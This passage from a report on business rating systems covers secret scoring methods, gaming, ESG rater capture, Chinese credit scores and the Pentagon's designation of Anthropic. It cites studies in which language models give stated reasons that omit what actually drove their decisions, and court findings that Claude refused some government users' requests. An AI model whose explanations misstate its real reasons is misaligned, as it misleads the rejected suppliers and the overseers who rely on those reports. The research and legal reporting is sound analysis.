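In August 2025, Zumholz found that only Zhejiang and Tianjin regularly published companies' general scores. In most other regions that had a score, a company could see its own by logging in to a government website or asking the authorities. In three places it couldn't find out its score. The national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation forbids charging companies to look up their grades but doesn't require anyone to publish them. It also states that the evaluation involves no subjective judgment, but choosing the weights requires judgment, and a company can't check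 the claim without seeing them.

Disputes over cybersecurity ratings are mostly about data. *Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Are Here To Stay*, from the research company Forrester, describes firms that scored undeservedly low because a rater had attributed someone else's systems to them. Knowing the weights doesn't help such a firm much. Its customers may also be monitoring its score without telling it, since 78% of risk professionals at large companies had adopted these rating platforms by late 2025, according to Forrester's *Announcing The Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Platforms Landscape, Q4 2025* (2025).

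### Whether a model's reasons are the real ones

A language model can explain any grade in plain English, but this may not solve the problem of secret methods. The explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not describe what produced the grade. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does.

Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers test it indirectly. In one common test, they change a single detail of the input and, if the decision changes, check whether the explanation mentions that detail. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the conclusions of such tests vary by task and model.

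Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two answers and give a reason. They labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet its reasons never mentioned the dates. On creative writing, the swap shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. A date can be relevant when judging a factual answer, but then the model's stated reason should include it. These models are old, and two others often mentioned the dates when judging factual answers.

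The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from newer ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. Other models played the observer, with and without the explanation. The measure was

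gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%, the share of the observer's errors that the explanation eliminates. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger models, which suggests that models have some information about how they decide.

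However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations (7.7% for GPT-5.2) were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it preferred not to intervene, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. If GPT-5.2's rate applied when a buyer rejected 200 suppliers, about 15 would get a seriously misleading reason.

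Rejected suppliers often hear that something was missing from their file, such as a safety policy. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons on small open models, using questions about films and people. When he added the supposedly missing fact and asked again, one group of three models chose the rejected candidate more often than when he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The result didn't hold for three other models, or when the first three had more candidates to choose from. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was already there. A supplier could spend money on a document that it had already sent, or that wouldn't change the decision.

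It isn't clear that better models will fix this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying changes that would reverse their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among some open models but not among the leading commercial ones.

The order in which a model works may matter more. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) showed that false labels on unchanged summaries influenced both a model's verdicts and its reasons. The effect was much weaker when the model first had to write notes citing specific passages, then score from those notes alone without editing them. A rater could do the same with company reports, though a biased model might still choose passages that fit its bias.

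People also give reasons that aren't the real ones, and a credit committee's published rationale doesn't prove what persuaded its members. But a rater can run a model again with one fact changed, which is impossible with a committee, so the rater should test the model's stated reasons before sending them to a supplier.

### The case for secret methods

The argument for secrecy has three premises:

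1. If a rater discloses its method, firms will game the score.
2. Gaming makes the score less accurate.
3. Accuracy matters more than explaining the score to the firms.

If all three are true, raters should keep their methods secret. This argument is more than an excuse for raters, because a dangerous firm that passes can harm people who never see the score.

American companies' reaction to the published list of negative words is good evidence for the first premise. But keeping a method secret doesn't stop firms from guessing it, and wrong guesses can make the score worse.

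Suppose a rater wants to pass firms whose quality is at least 60, and knows that every firm can easily add up to 10 points through presentation, so it sets the pass mark at 70. If the mark is public, every firm of quality 60 or more adds the points it needs and passes, and weaker firms fail. If the mark is secret and firms guess that it is 69, those between 59 and 69 add just enough points to reach 69, and those between 69 and 70 add nothing because they think they already pass. The rater then rejects every deserving firm below 70 because they all guessed one point too low.

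A careful firm would aim slightly above its guess of the pass mark. Secrecy can also help a rater that hasn't allowed for gaming. If the rater set the pass mark at 60 and published it, firms of quality 50 could pass by gaming the score. If the mark were secret and firms wrongly believed it was 55, those below 60 would stop short of 60, and the rater would make no mistakes.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls the difference in error between a secret and a public rule the "price of opacity". Ghalme, Nair and colleagues prove that this difference can be large even when people's guesses about the rule are nearly right, though it can also be negative. They also simulated gaming by loan applicants, using data from the lending website Prosper and a rule designed to withstand gaming. Secrecy reduced the rule's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a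 few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. Applicants with few contacts on the site learned less about the rule, so secrecy could hurt them more. Secrecy would probably also do more harm to small firms that lack a consultant who has seen a hundred other firms' scores.

Changing a secret rule often doesn't solve the problem, because firms will prepare for the old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies firms that respond to an average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. In some cases, the rater can at worst make about 1 / (1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would with a public rule, or five times as many if γ is 0.8.

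Whether the second premise holds depends on the indicator. A score becomes less accurate if firms raise it by avoiding certain words, but not if they raise it by replacing dangerous machines. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) model this difference in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*. They show that publishing a method can make its predictions more accurate, because it encourages people to improve the things that matter. The people being scored aren't always better off, since they may all have to spend more to keep up.

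Firms can improve most indicators without improving what those indicators measure. The PAYDEX payment score is a partial exception, because it uses suppliers' reports and a company can't raise it without paying somebody sooner. But the score is weighted by dollars, so a company short of cash can keep it high by paying its largest bills on time and its small suppliers late. An injury rate falls when a factory becomes safer, but also when it stops reporting injuries. The remedy for such indicators is to check the reports. Keeping the indicators secret would mainly stop honest firms from learning what to improve.

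A rater could therefore publish the indicators on which firms can score better only by improving, and hide those that merely predict trouble. This is sensible if firms can't guess the hidden indicators, but firms may neglect whatever the published ones don't cover.

The third premise is the weakest. Explanations help people find mistakes, even though a bank that had to choose between an accurate score and an understandable one would have good reason to choose accuracy. Taylor & Sons got the register corrected within three days because the false entry was public. If a lender had kept the same error in a private file, the company might never have known what to complain about.

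Even if all three premises were true, they would justify hiding only the method. Telling a supplier that it has a score, which fines are on its file and which buyer used them does little to help it game the score. There can be reasons to withhold particular records for a time, such as when a suspect could obstruct a fraud investigation or a complaint would identify a whistleblower, but they don't justify hiding all the data from every firm.

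### Scores that change after the fact

The argument for secrecy also depends on someone being able to check whether the secret score is accurate. Checking requires a record of the scores the rater gave before the outcomes were known.

Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found that the ESG rater Refinitiv changed its past scores. They downloaded its scores for 2011 to 2017 in September 2018 and again two years later. Between the two downloads, Refinitiv announced a new scoring method and applied it to old scores as well as new ones. For the same companies and years, the median score was 18% lower in the new data, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the entries in the top tenth were the same in both downloads.

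The rewriting also changed what the scores appeared to predict. In the original data, companies with better environmental and social scores didn't earn higher returns afterwards, but in the rewritten data they did, by 0.94 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of the score. No investor could have earned that extra return by following the scores, because the rewritten scores didn't exist at the time.

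In Refinitiv's new version, companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to get higher environmental and social scores for that year. Berg and colleagues think the likely reason is commercial, since investors pay for ESG ratings and prefer ones that predict returns. This is plausible but not proved. Refinitiv said it had adjusted the weights to suit each industry and now gave companies 0 instead of 0.5 on certain items they didn't report. The second change would favour companies that disclose more, and their shares may have done well for unrelated reasons. Refinitiv published few other details, so outsiders couldn't determine why the scores tracked returns.

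Smaller, unannounced changes continued. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, although only 6% of companies had any change in their underlying data. The scores are percentile ranks, so correcting one company's data can change its competitors' scores, which may explain part of this gap. Berg and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to changes in how Refinitiv combined the data, which are harder for outsiders to verify.

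As an extreme example, suppose a rater gives one company 80 and another 40, and the first goes bankrupt. The rater then revises its method, and its database now shows past scores of 35 for the first company and 75 for the second. Anyone who tests the scores with the revised database will conclude that the rater predicted the bankruptcy.

Raters should correct mistakes, but they can keep the original entry and add a dated correction. In January 2021 Refinitiv began selling an additional subscription to data showing its scores as they stood at each point in time, which lets paying customers check them. It would be safer if someone other than the rater also kept a copy.

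### When the model is replaced

Anyone can still calculate a listed company's Z-score for a past year from its accounts and share price, but a language model's grade may be impossible to reproduce after a few months because the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model. The buyer can ask the new model to explain the old grade, but the answer will be a new assessment of the file by a model that didn't produce that grade.

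*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's decisions and explanations can vary between runs even without an update. But Rastogi got repeatable choices by using open models, which he could keep unchanged, and turning off their randomness. When he asked 1,264 questions again without editing anything, he got the same choice every time.

A buyer that wants to be able to check its decisions later should keep the documents, the instructions, the model's exact version and settings, and the result of every run. If it can't keep the model itself, it also has to test the reasons for each decision at the time, because nobody can test them once the model is gone. For example, if the reason given for failing a supplier was its fines, the buyer can run the file again without them and save the result.

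Before switching models, the buyer can have the old and new models score the same past files. Suppose the new model scores those files 4 points lower on average, and a supplier's score falls from 66 to 61 after the switch. Most of that drop probably comes from the change of model, not from the supplier. Without this comparison, a supplier could lose its contracts because of a software update and spend months looking for what it did wrong.

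### Between secrecy and full disclosure

A rater can publish its rules and keep only the timing of its checks secret. Random checks work best on things an inspector can verify, so a rater that relies on the tone of documents has a better reason to keep its rules secret than one that counts accidents.

A rater could also show each score only to the firm it describes. SPRS does this with suppliers' results, although its formulas are public. The firm can find errors without its competitors learning about its late deliveries. But private disclosure won't keep a method secret for long. Ghalme and colleagues describe a German project in which members of the public donated their data to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, a consumer credit scorer. A consultant with many clients could do much the same with their scores. When scores are private, a firm also can't see whether the rater treated a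 similar company better, and researchers can't test the scores' accuracy.

A regulator can make that comparison if it has access to the full method and all the scores. It can protect trade secrets while checking whether a rater changed its old scores or gave similar firms different grades. This is probably the best arrangement for a method that really would stop working if firms knew it. But firms have to trust an inspection they can't see, and the regulator needs enough skill to do more than confirm that the rater followed its own procedures.

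If a language model assigns the grade, the regulator would have to run the model as well as read the method, because the written instructions don't determine the grade. It could, for example, change a company's name or remove a fine and see how the score changes. This is possible only if the rater has kept the model or can still access it.

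## Commercial and political capture

A score is captured when it is controlled by someone whose interests differ from its stated purpose, such as a client whose fees the rater wants to keep or an official who wants local companies to look good. This can happen even when the rater follows its method exactly, if the client or official helped write that method.

### Capture and open choice

A score can include political criteria without being captured. Suppose a city council votes to give builders up to ten extra points for training apprentices when they bid for city contracts. Builders who dislike the rule know about it and can campaign against it, and the council awards the points as it said it would. It would be capture if the city's safety office quietly added the same points to its safety score to please the council, because anyone relying on that score would think a dangerous builder with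 many apprentices was safer than it is.

The distinction works only if the score's stated purpose is specific enough to rule out some criteria. Almost any criterion fits a score for "trustworthiness" or "sustainability", so it is easy to allege that such a score has been captured but hard to prove it.

Outsiders rarely know a rater's motives, so researchers look for signs of bias in its scores. A rater may depart from its own method in ways that favour particular firms, or its scores may predict outcomes less accurately for firms with ties to it. The explanation may be innocent, such as an analyst knowing something the formula misses. But that knowledge should make the scores more accurate, which outsiders can check.

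### Payment by the rated firm

Credit rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was mostly in bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit.

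This is good evidence that payment affects ratings, since S&P had no other obvious reason to become more generous to those bonds specifically. It doesn't show whether the earlier or later ratings were more accurate, because S&P may have been too harsh before.

One advantage of charging issuers is that everyone can see the rating for free. If investors paid again, the pressure on raters would change direction but remain, because investors also have a stake in the ratings. A fund loses money if an agency downgrades a bond it holds, and an insurer that may buy only highly rated bonds can benefit from a generous rating on one that pays more interest.

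### Shopping for a lenient rater

A borrower that pays for its rating can often get preliminary opinions from several agencies and hire the most favourable one. When borrowers do this, published ratings will be too high even if every agency is honest.

Suppose each agency's score is the true value plus an error that is equally likely to be +d or −d, and the errors are independent. A borrower that asks n agencies and publishes the highest score gets +d unless all n agencies err downwards, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. On average, its published score is too high by

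d(1 − 1/2ⁿ) − d/2ⁿ = d(1 − 2/2ⁿ).

Suppose a borrower gets ratings from three agencies and publishes only the highest. If each agency is equally likely to rate too high or too low by the same amount, independently of the others, this shopping raises the published rating by an average of three-quarters of that amount. Errors of 2 points add 1.5 points, which hardly matters, but errors of 20 points add 15. Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) makes a similar argument: shopping does more harm when assets are complex, because honest raters then disagree more. An investor who knew how many agencies the borrower had asked could correct for this, but the borrower has no reason to disclose the number.

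The complex assets that mattered most before 2008 were collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The issuer of a CDO pools loans or bonds, often backed by mortgages, and sells slices of the pool. Suppose the pool is worth $100 million and the top slice is $70 million. The other slices absorb the first $30 million of losses, so the top slice may deserve an AAA rating. The issuer wants a bigger top slice because investors pay more for AAA securities. If the rater still gives it an AAA at $80 million, the other slices absorb only the first $20 million of losses.

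The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The downgrades alone don't prove capture, because the rating agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

Griffin and Tang (2012) offer better evidence in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* They compared the AAA slices of 916 CDOs with the sizes implied by a leading agency's own model. The agency often allowed larger slices than the model implied, and it made the biggest adjustments where the implied slices were smallest. If the analysts had been correcting the model's mistakes, the CDOs with large adjustments should have done no worse than the others, but their downgrades were more severe.

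A later paper, *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013), suggests that shopping was only part of the problem. CDO slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one of them. If issuers had only been picking the more lenient of two honest agencies, the slices with two AAA ratings should have been safer. The paper found that an agency adjusted its ratings upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which it calls catering. Hiring a second rater is therefore weak protection if both raters want the same client.

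Rating agencies may favour large clients more than small ones. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that mortgage securities from large issuers lost more value than similar securities with the same ratings from small issuers, especially among those sold from 2004 to 2006. Investors had demanded slightly higher interest from the large issuers when the securities were sold, so some had probably noticed the favouritism.

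### ESG raters with credit clients

Most large ESG raters earn their money from investors, and a company can't, by refusing to pay, stop MSCI from publishing a bad grade. But it can advertise its best rating, and since ESG raters disagree so much, many companies have a good one.

A rater can also have other business with the firms it rates. In 2019 Moody's bought the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P agreed to buy the ESG ratings business of RobecoSAM. Both buyers already sold credit ratings to many of the companies the ESG raters covered. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024) found in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* that after the purchases, the ESG ratings of companies that were paying for credit ratings rose compared with those of other companies, and rose more for companies that bought more.

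The inflated ratings became less informative about later ESG news. They should have become more informative if the new owners had used better knowledge of their clients to correct ratings that were too low. The bias was weaker for companies that disclosed more about their ESG record, presumably because an undeserved grade would have been easier to spot. This is the clearest evidence of commercial capture in ESG ratings, though it covers only two raters when their owners changed.

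The European Union's ESG rating law requires raters to keep credit ratings and consulting in a separate legal entity. This helps reduce the risk of one analyst doing both jobs, but it helps less with risks that come from a shared owner, because separate companies can have the same parent.

EcoVadis charges the suppliers it rates, but a supplier can't easily choose another rater because the customer asking for the rating usually decides which one to use. The fee is more like a cost of entering a market than a payment for a good grade. EcoVadis still has a reason to keep suppliers from giving up in frustration. A check like the ones above would require data on which suppliers renewed.

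China's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* has private credit agencies sell their evaluations to the people who use them. It forbids them to charge companies extra for correcting or updating information, because an agency that could would profit from its own mistakes. Trade associations may rate companies in their industry, but not for profit, and they must treat members and non-members alike, since an association could otherwise sell good grades as a benefit of membership.

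### Zhejiang's politically connected companies

China's public credit evaluations raise the possibility of political capture. Lin and Milhaupt tested it with a regression on 414 of Zhejiang's listed companies. A regression estimates how one thing varies with another while holding other factors constant. Theirs has the form

score = α + β × connected + effects of other variables + error,

where "connected" is 1 if any director or the chief executive had held a government or Party post at or above the level of division chief, and 0 if not. β is then the average gap in points between connected companies and otherwise similar ones. The regression also allowed for each company's size, age, market valuation, industry and city.

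| Variable | In the sample | Link with the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Political connection | 54% of companies | Higher |
| Majority or other state control | 15% of companies | None once other variables are included |
| Share owned by the state | 1% on average | None |
| Early adoption of Party-building clauses in the charter | About 25% of companies | None |
| Independent directors | 37% of the board on average | None |
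| Debt relative to assets | | Lower |
| Return on assets | | None |

The connected companies scored higher overall. When Lin and Milhaupt ran the same regression on each of the score's five categories, the advantage appeared only in Social Responsibility, which gives points for government awards, redlistings and charity. They found no sign that connected companies had better compliance records.

If a former official on the board could get fines cancelled, connected companies should have had higher Compliance scores, but they didn't. They may still have behaved worse than others and escaped some penalties, leaving them with an average record. Companies with more state ownership had higher Compliance scores. Lin and Milhaupt suggest that these companies may take more care to obey the law, or that officials may find them harder to punish.

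Some of the paper's results are confusingly worded. It reports that a 1% increase in leverage, meaning debt relative to assets, lowers the score by 50.785 points. If that meant one percentage point, a company with leverage ten percentage points higher would score over 500 points lower, but the gap between the best and worst scores in the province was only 394. The figure makes sense if leverage is on a scale from 0 to 1, in which case an increase of ten percentage points lowers the score by about five points.

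The data on directors also ended in March 2018, more than three years before the scores. By then, some directors with connections had probably left and others had arrived. Random errors of this kind usually make a link look weaker than it is. The result held when the researchers left out the chief executive, but was less certain when they used the percentage of directors with connections. It also comes from one province on one date, and shows only a correlation between connections and scores.

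The result could have several innocent explanations. A former official may know which awards exist and how to apply for them. Connected companies may also do more of what the awards recognise, such as paying for a school. The regression can't separate these explanations from favouritism because nobody measured the companies' good works independently of the awards.

In *Political Connection and Corporate ESG Performance*, Ding and Hu (2026) studied 3,932 listed Chinese companies from 2009 to 2022 and found that those whose chairman or general manager had political ties got higher ESG ratings from a commercial rater. They attribute this to closer media scrutiny, easier financing and more government subsidies, which would give companies both a reason and the means to improve their ESG performance.

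That would be a real improvement, but Ding and Hu's data support it only weakly. The simple correlation between connections and ESG ratings is 0.052, so connections alone account for about 0.3% of the variation. Connections have practically no correlation with subsidies or financing constraints, and a slightly negative one with media monitoring. Ding and Hu also use a more elaborate model that compares each company with itself over time, which can reveal links that simple correlations miss. Even so, connections may raise ESG ratings for the same reasons they raise Zhejiang's score, so a higher rating doesn't prove better conduct.

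Zhejiang's scoring seems open in one respect, because any company could look up in advance that awards and donations counted. But the offices that grant the awards use criteria that don't appear in the scoring guidelines, so an official who can't change a company's score directly can still raise it by giving the company an award. On this evidence, the score is badly labelled, since "public credit" suggests a record of meeting obligations, and it is vulnerable to capture through the awards, though the regression doesn't show that anyone has captured it.

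Lin and Milhaupt also worry that local officials will raise the scores of local companies to advance their own careers, and that foreign companies will find it harder to get the points for connections. The 2026 plan addresses some of these concerns by banning the use of credit evaluation to protect local firms. It also forbids using credit evaluation to interfere with companies' choice of trading partners or to reduce the public services a company is entitled to, and anyone who alters a result without authority can be punished.

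The ban should work best against crude methods, such as a city rule that only companies with a local A grade may bid. It would do less about awards, because the national standard still counts official ones. If a province gives most of its awards to local companies, those companies can score higher without anybody breaking the scoring rules.

### The American dispute over ESG ratings

In the United States, each side of the argument over ESG accuses the other of putting politics into finance. A 2021 Texas law restricts state funds' investment in financial companies that boycott energy companies. In 2022, Utah's leaders objected when S&P published ESG indicators for states alongside their credit ratings. A 2023 Florida law bars state and local governments from issuing ESG bonds and from hiring a rating agency whose ESG scores would directly lower their bond ratings.

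Supporters of these laws argue that voters and legislators should decide how fast to give up oil and gas. In their view, raters and fund managers are pursuing a climate policy that never passed Congress, using the savings of teachers and police officers who didn't agree to it. They also argue that a pension fund's duty is to earn money for its members, and that if an oil company can repay its debts, its credit should not suffer because a rater disapproves of oil.

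Opponents of these laws answer that a flood, a lawsuit or a carbon tax costs money whatever anyone thinks of climate policy, so a careful investor has to consider such risks. They argue that punishing investors for doing so makes them ignore relevant information. They see the laws as political interference on behalf of the energy industry, at the expense of the same pension fund members.

Each side has a point about the ratings. MSCI's focus on financial risk to the company supports the opponents. But MSCI treats harm to others as a sign of that risk, and whether such harm leads to losses for the company depends on future laws and lawsuits. A critic can reasonably suspect that a rater's hopes about those laws influence its forecasts. Comparing the forecasts with later losses would test this suspicion, but that is difficult for the reasons given earlier.

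The state laws are mostly open political choices, made in public by legislators whom voters can remove, but that doesn't make the laws wise. *Gas, Guns, and Governments*, by Garrett and Ivanov, studied Texas after its energy law and a similar firearms law led five large banks to leave the state's municipal bond market. It estimated that local governments would pay an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on the $32 billion they borrowed in the first eight months. A supporter could accept that cost on principle, but it is awkward for a law meant to protect the public's money.

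By the start of 2026 the dispute had spread to proxy advisers, the companies that tell shareholders how to vote. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring them to disclose when their advice rests on non-financial factors, but that August a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it against the two largest advisers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review the rules for proxy advisers, including those on ESG. S&P stopped publishing its separate ESG indicators in 2023, though it still discusses ESG risks in its credit reports.

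### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can also keep a company out of a market without any score. In 2026, officials at the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It is hard to say whether this was capture, and American judges disagree.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a dispute over the defence department's use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

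On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

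The formal designations followed in early March under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

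The department argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not a supplier, must decide how the military operates within the law. It feared that Claude might refuse a task or that Anthropic might alter the model during an operation. Officials also complained in a memorandum that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, had questioned the use of Claude in one, and had become increasingly hostile in the press. The demand did not single out Anthropic, since Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term.

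Anthropic argued that it had set limits on its product openly, and that this was the opposite of sabotage. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. It had offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also argued that the designation punished it for its public views.

#### Two courts, two laws

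On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims about the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. She held that the government had retaliated against the company's speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and misapplied the law. She relied heavily on the government's behaviour. Its threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential, which is hard to reconcile with Claude being a danger. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said the two sides were "very close". The judge also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

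On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 law. It held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions, and had given the company a fair chance to respond.

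The judges disagreed mainly about whether the law requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that criticises the ruling, sets out both positions. The majority read "manipulate" as simply to operate or control, so Anthropic's actions matter regardless of its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

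The two courts also emphasised different facts about Claude. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the department tests each model first. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One such case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it. Both courts' points can be true, because a model's training can cause it to refuse a task even if its maker can no longer access it.

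Whether this was capture depends on what the designation was for. If it is meant to keep out saboteurs, using it against a supplier over a contract dispute serves some other interest. But excluding Anthropic fits if the purpose is to make sure that military software does what commanders lawfully ask. There is also a fair argument for a broader measure than choosing another supplier, since that alone wouldn't have removed Claude from products that contractors sell to the department.

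Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors is much harder to defend on either reading, since it covered work unrelated to defence. The government retreated from the ban in court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the government's lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and that the section 3252 designation didn't even stop them from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

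On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

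### What an AI judge should do with the label

Suppose a hospital uses an AI judge to compare software suppliers, and the file on Anthropic contains the words "supply-chain risk". A model trained mostly on examples of this label being applied to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments may infer that Anthropic has such ties too, which nobody in the litigation established. The AI judge also needs information about which designation the file refers to and the relevant date.

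| Date in 2026 | Section 3252 designation | 2018 Act designation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | In force | In force |
| 1 April | Blocked by a preliminary injunction | In force |
| 1 September | Struck down | In force, under challenge |
| 1 October | Struck down | Upheld |
| 20 November | Struck down | Upheld, rehearing requested |

The injunction in the second row dates from 26 March, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). A model whose training data ended in early September might report that a court had struck down the designation, which would be true of only one of the two designations. It should therefore look up the current status and cite the ruling.

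The AI judge should then assess whether the buyer may use the supplier separately from how risky the supplier is. A defence contractor has to obey a valid exclusion on the work it covers, even if the contractor thinks the designation is unjust, but the hospital has no such duty. SPRS already makes this distinction by showing excluded companies in grey instead of giving them a low score. An AI judge can record the designation in a separate field, with the law, scope, date and status, and add no penalty points for the label itself.

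Some of the facts behind the dispute may still matter to the hospital, so the AI judge should not ignore it altogether. If the hospital needs software that never refuses a lawful request, it should ask about the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and test Claude on its own tasks. The ban on autonomous weapons is irrelevant to the hospital. The AI judge should weigh such facts as it would if no official had used the label.

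One designation can produce hundreds of news articles, and a model may treat them as hundreds of separate warnings. The developer can group the articles by event so that each event counts once. The hospital can also run the file with and without the label and compare the grades. If adding the label lowers the grade sharply, the model is relying on the Pentagon's conclusion without evaluating the reasons for it.

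Claude may be lenient towards its maker, Anthropic, but a competitor's model could be harsh towards it, and that model's maker might gain a customer if Anthropic lost one. A person at the hospital should read the two rulings before the hospital bases any decision on the label.

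## Contestability

Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court over the label it was given, but a small supplier with a wrong score usually has to start by asking the rater that made the mistake to correct it.

Contestability has seven parts, and the supplier whose file contains two of another company's fines needs most of them. Notice means the supplier learns that it has a score. Access means it can see the fines on its file, and reasons mean it can find out whether the fines are why it failed. Correction means the rater removes the false entries. Independent review means somebody else decides if the rater refuses. Relief means the supplier doesn't lose contracts over the fines during the dispute. Finally, the correction has to reach everyone who copied the record.

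Even with a cooperative rater, a supplier needs notice, access, correction and the spread of that correction. A system can provide most of these and still fail. If each works for 80% of firms, independently of the others, all four work for only about 41% of firms (0.8⁴). Taylor & Sons had the first three within days of the false report about it, but the company failed because the correction did not spread.

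### Objection and credit repair in China

In China, a company can object to a record it says is wrong. If it accepts the record but says it has put things right, it can instead apply for credit repair, which asks the authorities to stop publishing and using the record. The National Development and Reform Commission set out the rules for both in *信用修复管理办法* (Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair), which took effect on 1 April 2026.

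A company can object through Credit China, the government's website for these records, but according to CMS, the authority checks only whether the record contains an error or omission, has expired, or differs from the official decision behind it. If inspectors fined the wrong factory and the website reports the fine accurately, this review won't correct the mistake. The factory has to take its objection to the authority that fined it, which must consider whether the fine was justified. A company blacklisted by the market regulator, for example, has 30 days to object, and the regulator then has five working days to decide whether to take the case.

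The Measures give the authority seven working days to finish checking an objection to what Credit China publishes. It can take longer if it tells the company beforehand, with no limit on the extension. Objections to a grade, rather than a record, go to the department that issued the grade. The State Council's *Implementation Plan* requires the department to deal with them promptly but sets no deadline.

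To get an independent review, a company has to challenge the penalty itself through an administrative appeal or a lawsuit. The record stays public in the meantime unless the court or the reviewing authority suspends the penalty.

Credit repair depends on how serious the record is.

| Level | Typical records | Earliest application for repair | Longest normal publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Warnings, small fines | Once the company has complied | 3 months, if published at all |
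| General | Larger fines, confiscations | After 3 months | 1 year |
| Serious | Very large fines, loss of a licence, national blacklists | After 1 year | 3 years |

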